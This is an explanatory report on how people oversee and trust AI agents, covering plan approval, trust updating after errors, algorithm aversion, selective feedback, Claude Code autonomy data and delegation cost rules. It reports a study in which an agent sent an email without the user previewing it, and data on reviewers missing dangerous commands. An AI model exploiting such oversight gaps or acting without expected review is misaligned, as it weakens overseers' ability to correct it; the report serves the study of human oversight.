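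The reviewer could also stop the agent after step 4, check some of the copied numbers, and then let it continue. The spreadsheet agent had a button for stopping partway, which 6 of the 24 participants used. Ordinary programs can run most of the checks in the table without taking up the reviewer's time, as long as the results come from those programs rather than from the agent's summary.

### Approving an action when it is ready

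Someone who approves a plan to write and send an email hasn't seen the email yet. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied what happens when an agent sends the email without the user seeing it first. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students had it find a payment deadline, write and send an email to a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule, and check which version of an assignment to submit.

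After each task, students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 3.10 for the email task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other tasks. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email task and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the others. All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking.

Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret. People accept that the agent did the work competently but wish it hadn't acted without their permission. It isn't clear that the agent lacked permission here, since the task was to send the email. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send it, but still wanted "a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions" before a person had reviewed them. Approving a step in advance doesn't seem to feel the same as approving the specific email.

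The study is small, and all the students did the tasks in the same order. They also gave the email the lowest rating for success (3.70, compared with at least 4.30 for the others), so some of their discomfort may have been about its content. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people object most to actions that are both irreversible and visible to others. But only the email task had the agent take such an action, so the study can't separate the effects of the two features. It also measured whether students wanted a preview, not whether a preview would have helped them find mistakes.

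For the migration, the same idea would mean asking for a second approval just before the agent deletes the old column. By then the reviewer can see the comparison of phone numbers, the list of programs that use the column and the result of the backup test. The reviewer makes two decisions instead of 60. But if nearly every deletion is safe, the second approval could become routine as well.

### How long a plan can be

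A more detailed plan shows more of the agent's decisions, but the detail helps only if people read it. Kumar and colleagues limited their plans to seven steps of one sentence each and left out low-level details. Ghosh and colleagues used six-step plans in their main tasks. One participant in *Plan-Then-Execute* called the plans "far, far too detailed", and another mostly left them unchanged because they looked fine. Participants who could edit the plans also reported more mental demand and frustration. None of these studies compared short plans with long ones, so they don't show how long a plan can get before people miss more errors.

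A plan that described everything the agent would write would be as long as the work. Claude produces an average of 2,400 words per prompt in Claude Code, so a plan of that length would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Even after someone had reviewed the full plan, the agent could get a detail wrong that the plan had right, as happened in *Plan-Then-Execute*.

A seven-step plan becomes vaguer as the agent's task gets longer. If the shop asks for a whole new website, "migrate the customer database" might be a single step, and the plan would no longer show the deletion that the careful reviewer crossed out. The agent could instead present a short overall plan, then a detailed plan when it reaches each stage. With seven stages, the reviewer would read eight plans, which would take 40 minutes at five minutes each, compared with 140 minutes to approve 60 commands per stage.

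Reviewing detailed plans for only the two riskiest stages would cut the review time from 40 minutes to 15. But the reviewer would have to pick those stages from the overall plan, which might not mention that one of them deletes customer data.

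## How people change their trust after seeing an AI err

A reviewer who checks only the two riskiest stages of a seven-stage migration is trusting the agent with the other five. Trust here means a person's estimate of how often an AI system is right. People base that estimate largely on the successes and errors they have seen, so its accuracy depends on how well they learn from both and which errors they see.

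### How far one error should lower trust

Suppose someone has no idea how accurate an AI is and considers every accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely. Statisticians call this starting point a Beta(1,1) prior. After r right answers and w wrong ones, Bayes' rule gives:

**Estimated accuracy = (1 + r) / (2 + r + w)**

The formula adds one right answer and one wrong one to those the person has actually seen, so the estimate starts at 50%. After 19 right answers and 1 wrong one, it is 20/22, or 91%. After 99 right and 1 wrong, it is 100/102, or 98%.

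How much a first error should lower the estimate depends on how many right answers came before it:

| Right answers before the first error | Estimate before the error | Estimate after it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 17 points |
| 4 | 83% | 71% | 12 points |
| 19 | 95% | 91% | 4 points |
| 99 | 99% | 98% | 1 point |

An early error matters more because it is a larger share of what the person knows about the AI, but its effect should fade. Someone who sees an error first and then 19 right answers should end up with the same estimate of the AI's accuracy, 91%, as someone who sees the error last.

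Few people start with no idea how accurate an AI is. A developer who has used similar agents might start with the equivalent of 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and so estimate that the agent is right 90% of the time. One error would then lower that estimate only to 86%.

The formula also assumes that the AI's accuracy stays the same and that each answer is independent of the others. When a company releases a new version of its agent, the old record becomes weaker evidence. Some errors also reveal a fault that will recur. If an agent's billing code skips one refund, it will probably skip them all, so people should trust its handling of refunds much less, even if their trust in the rest of its work barely changes.

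A lower estimate of an AI's accuracy isn't always a reason to stop using it. Someone who gets 80% of answers right alone should still prefer an AI whose estimated accuracy has fallen from 95% to 91%.

### Algorithm aversion

People often make that last comparison badly. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people could bet on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. In the first, 361 participants used application data, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well business students had done in their degree. The model used the same data.

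Some participants saw the model's forecasts for 15 students alongside the true results. Others made their own forecasts and saw how those turned out, and the rest did both or neither. Everyone then forecast results for ten more students and chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

People who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it, and the same happened in all three later studies that made this comparison. Yet the model's forecasts were more accurate than people's every time. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90–97% larger when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Across the five studies, 741 participants saw both the model's forecasts and a person's, and the 83% who saw the model do better were still among the least likely to choose it.

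People lost confidence in the model in all four studies after seeing it perform. Their confidence in the human forecaster fell significantly in only one, although the human made larger errors. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose faith in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

Some of the lost confidence was justified, however. In the largest study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and themselves about 17. The true figures were 6 and 2. Participants who had seen both perform gave more realistic estimates, about 16 and 9, and still expected the model to do better than they would.

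Many participants made the mistake of betting on their own forecasts even when they thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right. Of the participants who thought this, 63% bet on the model if they hadn't seen it perform, but only 55% did if they had. Betting on the model would have earned an average of 49 cents, compared with 30 cents for betting on their own forecasts.

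These studies are weaker evidence of how people react to a rare error. The model's forecasts for the business students missed by an average of about 23 percentiles, so participants saw a series of misses, some of them large. A developer whose agent fails once in 20 tasks sees mostly successes. Dietvorst and colleagues also leave open whether people would abandon an algorithm many times more accurate than they are.

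### Algorithm appreciation

A few years later, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported what looks like the opposite result. The researchers had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph, then let them revise their guess after seeing advice that he weighed 163 pounds. Some were told the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from other people.

Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved their guesses toward the advice. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds, received advice of 163 and changed to 153 would have moved halfway, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. On average, people gave a weight of 0.45 to advice labeled as an algorithm's and 0.30 to advice labeled as other people's. The algorithm label also gave advice more influence when people forecast the chart positions of songs and guessed whether one stranger would find another attractive.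 Asked to predict the result about attraction, 119 researchers on average wrongly expected people to prefer human advice.

People may start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it once they see errors, which would reconcile the findings on algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion. In the appreciation experiments, nobody had seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the aversion studies, people who hadn't seen the model perform either preferred it or were indifferent.

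People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it would replace. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 people who had seen no forecasts, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's judgment, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some of what looks like distrust of algorithms is therefore people's confidence in their own judgment.

Expertise may strengthen that confidence. In another of their experiments, 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary online participants, who gave it more weight.

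This explanation doesn't account for some results. Logg and colleagues mention an older experiment in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it err, and others in which people relied more on friends than on algorithms for recommendations of books, movies and jokes.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still use it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, some received an estimate that an algorithm had computed from 314 people's guesses. They would have done best to adopt it outright, but they moved their own estimates only about a third of the way toward it. Others received one person's guess and moved about a quarter of the way, when halfway would have been best. People therefore gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the human advice, but fell further short of the best weight for it.

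### Learning about one AI across three tasks

Neither line of research tracked people's estimates from one answer to the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tracked them for 240 online participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Each participant worked with the same simulated AI assistant on three tasks in random order, with ten questions per task. The researchers fixed the assistant's accuracy at 30% for spotting grammar errors, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures.

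For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next question right.

To compare these estimates with Bayes' rule, the researchers needed to know how firmly each person held their first one. So before each task they also asked what participants would believe if the AI's next answer turned out right, and if it turned out wrong. Someone who starts at 70% and would move to 75% after a right answer, or 58% after a wrong one, holds that view as firmly as if they had already seen five answers. The change that Bayes' rule prescribes after answer number t is:

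**Change in estimate = (result − previous estimate) / (n₀ + t)**

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n₀ is the number of answers the person's starting view counts as. It is 2 for the person with no prior knowledge and 5 in this example. If the first answer is wrong, the estimate should change by (0 − 0.70) / 6, a drop of about 12 points. The denominator grows with t, so later errors should lower the estimate less.

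Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction but, on average, by only 52% as much as the rule prescribed. In the example, the first error would lower the estimate by about 6 points instead of 12.

Slow updating leaves people with too much trust in a weak system and too little in a strong one. If the AI gets three of the ten grammar questions right, Bayes' rule lowers this person's estimate of its accuracy from 70% to 43%. If they update at half that pace, their estimate falls only to 57%, even though the AI is right 30% of the time. If it gets nine of the ten picture questions right, their estimate rises to 77% instead of 83%.

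The 52% figure is somewhat uncertain because many participants' answers about what they would believe didn't make sense as probabilities. The strictest analysis therefore covers 3,430 updates out of 7,200 trials. Looser rules that kept more of the data gave 47–49%. If the remaining answers were also imprecise, people may have learned faster than the comparison suggests.

Half-sized updates don't necessarily contradict algorithm aversion, in which people react too strongly to errors. The 52% is an average over right and wrong answers, so people might still have reacted more strongly to the wrong ones. The aversion studies also measured bets, which are choices rather than estimates. A small change in people's estimate of an AI can change whether they use it, if they rated the two options about equally to begin with.

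Participants also carried expectations from one task to the next. A final estimate 10 points higher in one task went with a starting estimate about 3 points higher in the next. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because their experiment made the AI's accuracy on grammar unrelated to its accuracy on pictures, but participants couldn't know that. Someone who has just watched an assistant fail at grammar has some reason to doubt it elsewhere, and carrying over 3 points in 10 may be sensible. Carrying over trust is riskier with a real agent that writes fluent, well-organized reports but is much less reliable at changing a database.

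### Trust in the AI and confidence in oneself

These estimates predicted what people did. Participants let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they were confident in themselves. With both estimates on a scale from 0 to 1, a logistic regression gave coefficients of +1.92 for belief in the AI's accuracy and −1.54 for self-confidence, each with the other held constant.

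These coefficients imply that someone who hands half of the questions to the AI would hand over about 59% if their trust rose by 20 points, or about 42% if their self-confidence rose by 20 points instead. If both rose by 20 points, the effects would nearly cancel out, as one would expect if people compare the AI with themselves. The link with trust was weakest for the picture questions, which people often handed over anyway.

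The experiment didn't manipulate either belief, so the regression can't prove that changing someone's confidence would change what they delegate. If it would, an AI system could affect how much people check it by changing their confidence, without becoming more accurate. For example, the developer who released a feature in Go may have accepted code he would have questioned in a language he knew.

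### Errors that nobody sees

Participants in this experiment saw the correct answer every time, even when they had let the AI answer for them, but reviewers rarely do. They usually learn that an output they accepted was wrong only if someone checks it or something goes wrong, so a person who stops checking also largely stops learning about the AI's errors. Researchers call this selective feedback, meaning that people's earlier choices affect which outcomes they learn.

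Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time and never changes. Its reviewer checks the first 20 outputs carefully and finds two errors. After that the reviewer accepts everything unread, and only one error in ten comes to light, perhaps because a customer complains. The reviewer counts every other output as correct and uses the formula for estimated accuracy:

| Outputs so far | Errors the AI has made | Errors the reviewer knows about | Reviewer's estimate of accuracy | Actual accuracy |
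|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 86% | 90% |
| 120 | 12 | 3 | 97% | 90% |
| 520 | 52 | 7 | 98% | 90% |

The reviewer now believes that the AI errs in fewer than 2% of cases, when the true figure is 10%. The reviewer's arithmetic is correct, but it is based on counting every case with no reported error as a success. This low estimate also makes checking look less worthwhile, so the reviewer has even less reason to resume it.

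The reviewer could correct for this if they knew what share of errors comes to light. If one in ten does, the five errors found among the 500 unread outputs imply about 50 in total, an error rate of 10%. But the only way to learn that share is to check some of the accepted outputs.

Bad luck at the start can have the opposite effect. An AI that is right 90% of the time has an 8% chance of making at least two errors in its first five answers. A new user who sees exactly two would estimate its accuracy at 57% and might give up on it. An AI that is right only 70% of the time has a 17% chance of getting its first five answers right. A user who sees this would estimate its accuracy at 86% and might stop checking. If so, neither user will see much evidence that their estimate was wrong, because the first no longer uses the AI and the second isn't looking for its errors.

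Dietvorst and colleagues noted that people would be more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see. They considered this good news because their algorithm was more accurate than the people who rejected it. The same finding gives a reviewer responsible for catching errors a reason to distrust a good record that nobody has checked.

Biswas and colleagues defend their use of constant feedback partly by arguing that many real tools reveal errors quickly. For example, a programmer can run an AI's code to see whether it works. Running the code exposes crashes but can miss silent defects. A developer who learns only from test results is estimating how often the agent's code passes the tests, which could be far more often than the code is correct.

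Selective feedback also shapes which errors people worry about. If users always find out about an agent's formatting mistakes but almost never about its security holes, they will learn to check the formatting.

### Experienced users of Claude Code

The best evidence on how people's oversight changes with experience in real work is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published that February. The company compared users who had run different numbers of Claude Code sessions:

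| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent could act without any manual approval | about 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (around 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | about 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

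Anthropic's interpretation is that users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which suggests that they are still watching and may have learned when to intervene. Anthropic concludes that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

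The other reading is that people check less as they get used to the agent. On this reading, they stop approving actions, and the extra interruptions make up for only a small part of the lost scrutiny. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasized that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate did nearly double, but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting.

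The reasons people gave for interrupting, as classified by Claude, only partly support the idea of better-targeted oversight. In 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users gave missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, users had all the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. If the 32% also applies to experienced users, they stopped the agent to inform or correct it in about 3 in 100 turns.

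The study doesn't measure how often the agent went wrong, so we can't tell whether that interruption rate is high. Suppose 10 turns in 100 contain a serious mistake and an experienced user interrupts 9 of the 100, a rate of 9%. If six of those interruptions stop a mistake, the user catches 60% of the mistakes. If only one does, and the other eight deal with slowness or a change of plan, the user catches 10%.

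Several other differences could produce the same pattern:

- Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from them.
- Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people gradually finding the setting they wanted all along.
- The most experienced users were unusual people. The data cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. They may have been keener on automatic approval from the start than people who tried the product and left.

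Selective feedback makes the rise in automatic approval especially hard to interpret. Users could be approving more because careful checking taught them that the agent was reliable, or because they checked less and so saw fewer of its errors.

Anthropic's figures for its own employees fit the more favorable explanation, that people intervene less because the agent needs less help. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so a task with an error that neither Claude nor the user noticed would count as a success.

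In data on other companies' agents, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. This is less reassuring, because one might expect the reverse if people were focusing on the work that most needed their attention. But complex work isn't always risky, and Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

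Experienced users probably lose little by giving up permission prompts, since most testers in the company's later experiment approved the dangerous command. Watching the agent and interrupting it could easily work better than the prompts, but only for people who do watch, and the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely did.

Interrupting also works better for reversible errors. A user who notices after ten minutes that the agent is rewriting the wrong part of a program has lost ten minutes, but a command that deletes customer data can finish before anyone interrupts it. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions in its data on other companies' agents were irreversible, so requiring advance approval for those would rarely interrupt people and would cover the cases where watching is least useful.

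To test whether experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, researchers could plant the same mistakes in the sessions of new and experienced users and count how many each group stops. This would settle more than usage statistics can. Software also suits this style of oversight because people can test code before they release it. In law or medicine, where checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it, experience could make people more trusting without making them any better at knowing when to step in.

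## How people decide which tasks to delegate

Someone who gives a task to an AI system also has to decide whether to check the result. The two decisions depend on each other, because a task that takes a long time to check may not be worth delegating.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let c be the cost of checking one output and L the loss from an undetected error. A check finds an error with probability p × h, the error rate times the detection rate, so it prevents an average loss of p × h × L. Checking is worthwhile when:

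**c < p × h × L**

Suppose a check costs $20, the reviewer catches half of all errors, and an undetected error costs $2,000. Checking then saves money when the error rate exceeds 20 / (0.5 × 2,000), or 2%. If the reviewer catches only 15% of errors, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers rejected dangerous commands, the threshold rises to 6.7%.

| Loss from an undetected error | Check if p exceeds (h = 50%) | Check if p exceeds (h = 15%) |
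|---|---|---|
| $200 | 20% | 67% |
| $2,000 | 2% | 6.7% |
| $200,000 | 0.02% | 0.07% |

A reviewer who misses more errors should check fewer tasks, because each of their checks prevents less damage. A team whose reviewers miss many errors might do better to improve its checks than to add more.

The rule leaves out the cost of rejecting correct work. If the reviewer also rejects 5% of correct outputs and redoing each one costs $40, the effective cost of a check is about $22 and the first threshold rises from 2% to 2.2%.

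A person can use the same numbers to decide which tasks to delegate. Suppose they could do the task without mistakes for $100, and the AI costs almost nothing to run. If checking catches 50% of errors, delegating and checking costs $20 plus an average of $1,000 × p for the errors that get through, where p is the AI's error rate. This total is below $100 if p is below 8%. The cheapest option is therefore for the person to accept the output unread if the error rate is under 2%, delegate and check if it is between 2% and 8%, and do the task themselves if it is higher. A person who also makes mistakes should delegate more. If they err in 3% of cases, doing the task costs them $160 on average, including the mistakes, and delegating with a check is cheaper up to an AI error rate of 14%.

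### Why an average error rate isn't enough

An AI system's average error rate can lead to the wrong decision, because the rate differs from task to task. Suppose an agent produces 80 routine edits with an error rate of 0.5% and 20 database changes with an error rate of 11%, for an average of 2.6%. With the costs above and a detection rate of 50%, the options compare as follows:

| What the team checks | Cost of checking | Average loss from undetected errors | Total |
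|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $5,200 | $5,200 |
| Everything | $2,000 | $2,600 | $4,600 |
| Only the database changes | $400 | $3,000 | $3,400 |

Someone who knows only the average would check everything, since 2.6% is above the threshold. Knowing the two separate rates triples the savings, from $600 to $1,800.

A team that already checks a type of task doesn't need to estimate p and h separately. The share of checks that find an error is p × h, and at these costs checking is worthwhile if that share is above 1%. Showing that the share is lower takes many checks. If a reviewer finds no errors in n checks, the team can be 95% confident that the true share is below roughly 3/n, so it would need about 300 checks without finding an error before it could stop checking. At $20 each, these would cost $6,000 for one type of task. The team would also have to decide which tasks count as the same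 type, and a new version of the AI could make the results obsolete.

Few people keep such records. They usually form an impression of where the AI fails and delegate accordingly.

### Learning where an AI fails

An AI's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how people learn this boundary. In an online game, players decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. They could accept a recommendation from an AI called Marvin or click a button that always gave the right answer. The researchers generated the correct answers at random, so players could learn when to trust Marvin but not how to judge the objects themselves.

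Players gained 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for using the button. If Marvin is wrong with probability p, accepting earns an average of 4 − 20p cents, so accepting beats using the button only when p is below 20%. This is the checking rule with c = 4 cents, h = 100% and L = 20 cents, because using the button saves 16 cents when the recommendation is wrong but gives up 4 cents when it is correct.

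Players got closer to the best strategy as they gained experience, but some did so indirectly. One player faced an AI, Marvin, that failed on every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, the player stopped trusting Marvin on those but still accepted its answers on small blue ones. The player then learned to override Marvin on small blue circles, and made another mistake on a red one before realizing that color didn't matter. Most of the player's mistakes came before round 45.

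Players earned more when one rule, such as "red squares", described Marvin's errors than when they had to learn two, such as "red squares and small circles". They generally earned less when objects had more visible features, because each error then had more possible explanations.

Learning was hardest when errors could occur anywhere. In one version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fit the rule and 15% of the others. The best strategy was the same as with a clean boundary, because 15% is below the break-even rate and 85% is far above it. But the share of players who made the correct decision stayed close to 50%. Players improved with practice when Marvin failed on only some of the objects that fit the rule and never on objects that didn't fit it.

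These players had two advantages over someone who works with an agent. They saw the results of their choices within seconds, and each object had only a few features. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to remove people who weren't trying, which may have made learning look easier than it is. But a programmer understands code and can guess why an error occurred, while the players had no reason to expect small circles to be difficult.

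According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper on human-AI teams, little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors. This gap matters more than it did in 2019 because people now give more tasks to agents.

### Generalizing from one answer to another task

Nobody can try an AI on every task before delegating, so people infer how it will do on one task from how it did on another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such inferences for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Online participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

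For most random pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimate. To find pairs that would change people's estimates, the researchers trained a small language model to predict which ones would, then showed participants more of those. Across 10,000 random pairs, the model's average predicted probability that people would revise their estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

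The difficulty of the first question seemed to matter too. In one example, people who saw a model answer a basic question about color correctly were unlikely to change their view of whether it could answer a complex chemistry question, but they were more likely to change it if the model got the color question wrong. This is a reasonable way to judge a person, since someone who fails at easy questions will usually fail at hard ones. But a language model can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. Llama-2, a model from 2023, calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked which positions players held in one soccer puzzle but not in a nearly identical one.

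A more capable AI can therefore make more mistakes on the tasks people give it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose there are 100 questions on each of the three subjects. A user who understands the first model's limits gives it only the arithmetic, and it gets all 100 questions right. A user who sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus might give it all 300 questions, and it gets the 100 on single-variable calculus wrong. The second user also gets 100 more correct answers than the first, and whether that makes up for the errors depends on how much harm the errors do. It easily could for homework practice, but not for calculating drug doses.

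The researchers then compared eight language models with the expectations that people were likely to form. GPT-4, the most capable, matched them best for users who would rely on an answer if they were at least 50% sure of it, but worst for users who needed to be 99% sure. The researchers attribute the poor match to false confidence in larger models. The 99% result is weak because the eight models' scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers sampled only 500 pairs of questions. They also used the trained model's predictions of people's beliefs instead of asking people about each pair.

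All eight models are now out of date, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. The way people generalize may last longer, though it could change as they gain experience with AI. In the 2026 experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people still carried over some of their trust from one task to the next.

### The jagged frontier

Consultants in a 2023 field experiment had a similar problem with realistic work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4. On product development tasks, those with access completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better.

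The researchers designed another task so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. Consultants had to recommend a business strategy using a spreadsheet and interview notes. About 84% of those without AI reached the right answer, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to do so. The frontier in the title is the boundary between what the AI can and can't do. It's jagged because two tasks that seem equally difficult to a consultant can lie on opposite sides of it.

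A current AI system might solve the second task easily, so the experiment doesn't show what AI can do today. Its more lasting finding is that skilled professionals followed the AI on a task they could usually do better without it. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary consulting, because the researchers chose a task the AI would fail.

Better AI doesn't necessarily make the frontier smoother. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) explains why by comparing an AI's knowledge to a bridge. The pillars are tasks whose answers the AI knows, and between them it has to guess from the nearest known answers. Guesses in the middle of a span get less reliable as the span gets longer.

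Suppose the spans between a bridge's pillars alternate between 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long ones. Weighted by distance, the average span is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 meters. Similarly, a test that gives each area equal weight understates how often users run into an AI's weak areas. In the basic version of the model, where the pillars stand at random positions, the AI's average error on such a test is half the average error users encounter.

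Doubling the number of pillars shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters. Every part of the bridge is safer, but the longer spans still make up 80% of the distance people cross. Likewise, the AI makes smaller errors on average, but its weak areas are still just as weak relative to its strong ones.

### What it is worth to know the local error rate

Gans uses this model to work out how much users gain if they can see how reliable the AI is on each task. He gives an error-free answer a value of 1 and doing without the AI a value of 0. Using the AI on a given task is worth:

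**Value = 1 − (expected squared error / q)**

Here q is the error at which the user would do just as well without the AI. It is low when mistakes are costly or hard to find. The ratio of q to the AI's average error, called R, then determines what users should do. Someone who knows only the average gets 1 − 1/R per task from using the AI for everything, so they should use it only if R is at least 1. Someone who knows the expected error on each task can use the AI where the value is positive and do without it elsewhere. The model's formulas give these average values per task:

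| R | Knows only the average | Knows the error on each task | Gain from knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (doesn't use the AI) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Local knowledge is worth most when R is 1, where the user is nearly indifferent between using the AI for everything and not using it at all. There, it provides about a third of the value of a perfect answer on every task. When R is 2, most of the AI's answers are good enough to use, so there is less to gain from avoiding the bad ones. But R falls as the stakes rise. An AI with an R of 2 for internal memos could have an R of 0.5 for contracts, where its user can tolerate only a quarter as much error.

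The model also explains why users are slow to learn which tasks an AI does reliably. From each check, they learn something about similar tasks but little about different ones. A user can cover the range with relatively few checks if tasks vary in only one way, such as document length, but if they vary in ten ways, nearly every task is unlike the ones the user has checked. Under one of the standard assumptions Gans considers, with moderately uneven reliability, halving the guaranteed limit on a user's uncertainty takes about 3 times as many checks when tasks vary in one way and 64 times as many when they vary in ten.

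This model is theoretical and isn't based on data, so a company can't use the numbers in the table to decide what to spend on measuring error rates. It treats an AI's knowledge as points along a line and assumes that answers between them vary at random. It also assumes that the informed user sees the AI's exact reliability on every task, which no real tool provides. The reasoning about serious and minor errors depends less on these details, and it is consistent with the example of the database changes, where separate error rates tripled the savings.

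### When an update changes the errors

Users who have learned where an AI fails may have to relearn this when its developer releases a new version. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to the hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor knows she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor may accept these mistakes because she learned to trust the old version on those patients.

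The researchers tested this in the assembly-line game. Players saw 150 objects, and after the first 75 Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors. For example, Marvin might go from failing on all blue squares to failing only on small ones. These players earned more than people whose AI stayed the same. For others, the update also introduced new errors, and they earned less than people with the old, less accurate version. Their performance recovered as they learned the new error pattern, so they might eventually earn more with the updated version if it stayed in use long enough.

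An update's compatibility can be measured as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. If accuracy rises from 90% to 95% with a compatibility of 97%, the new version fails on 3% of the cases the old one got right, or 2.7% of all cases. Its total error rate is 5%, so more than half of its errors occur where users had good reason to trust it.

Real updates can be much less compatible than that. The researchers trained simple prediction models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on criminal reoffending, credit risk and hospital deaths. The larger training set made every model more accurate, but compatibility was only between 40% and 76%. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a drastic update, and these models are far simpler than today's AI agents, so the percentages are weak evidence of how compatible a new release of a coding agent would be.

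Developers can reduce the problem by training the new version with an extra penalty for errors on examples that the old version got right. In these tests, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible and lowered accuracy only a little, while a strong one lowered it noticeably.

Users may not benefit from an AI update even if it introduces no new errors. Gans considers a user who delegates only the tasks on which the AI has proved safe. If an update makes the AI reliable at a very different kind of task, the user never tries it on that task and so never discovers the improvement. For example, a developer who stopped trusting an agent with database work two years ago may still be writing every migration by hand. Improvements are easier to discover on tasks similar to those the user already delegates.

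After an update, users should check more of what they used to accept and occasionally try tasks they used to avoid. A team can do both at once by running the new version on a set of old tasks with known answers, as long as those tasks still resemble its current work.

### How well people choose what to delegate

People also have to judge their own ability. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) had people classify images with an AI that was more accurate than they were. The pair did better than the AI alone when the AI could pass images to people, but people gained nothing from choosing which images to pass to the AI.

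Participants appreciated the AI's help, so distrust didn't explain the difference. They tried to follow a sensible strategy, keeping the images they felt sure about and handing over the rest, but they were poor judges of which images they would get right. The AI's uncertainty was a better guide to which images to delegate, so the AI improved the results even when it delegated to people who weren't very good at the task.

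People who overestimate their own accuracy may keep tasks that the AI would do better. For example, someone who believes they are right 90% of the time on a type of task, but is actually right 75% of the time, would keep it even if they knew the AI was right 85% of the time. That choice lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment overestimated themselves in a similar way.

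People may also want to delegate different tasks from those the checking rule recommends. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) asked Americans how much they would want AI involved in 100 tasks, from cleaning the house to medical diagnosis. Each person considered one task and chose among doing it without AI, leading with the AI's help, letting the AI lead, and automating it fully. Most preferred to lead with some help. No task's average rating favored full automation.

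People's preference for automation was most closely related to their trust in the AI's ability and values. They wanted less automation for tasks that required social skills or creativity. Risk, which included how much harm a failure would cause, had no significant relationship with their preference. In terms of the checking rule, people seemed to consider p but not L.

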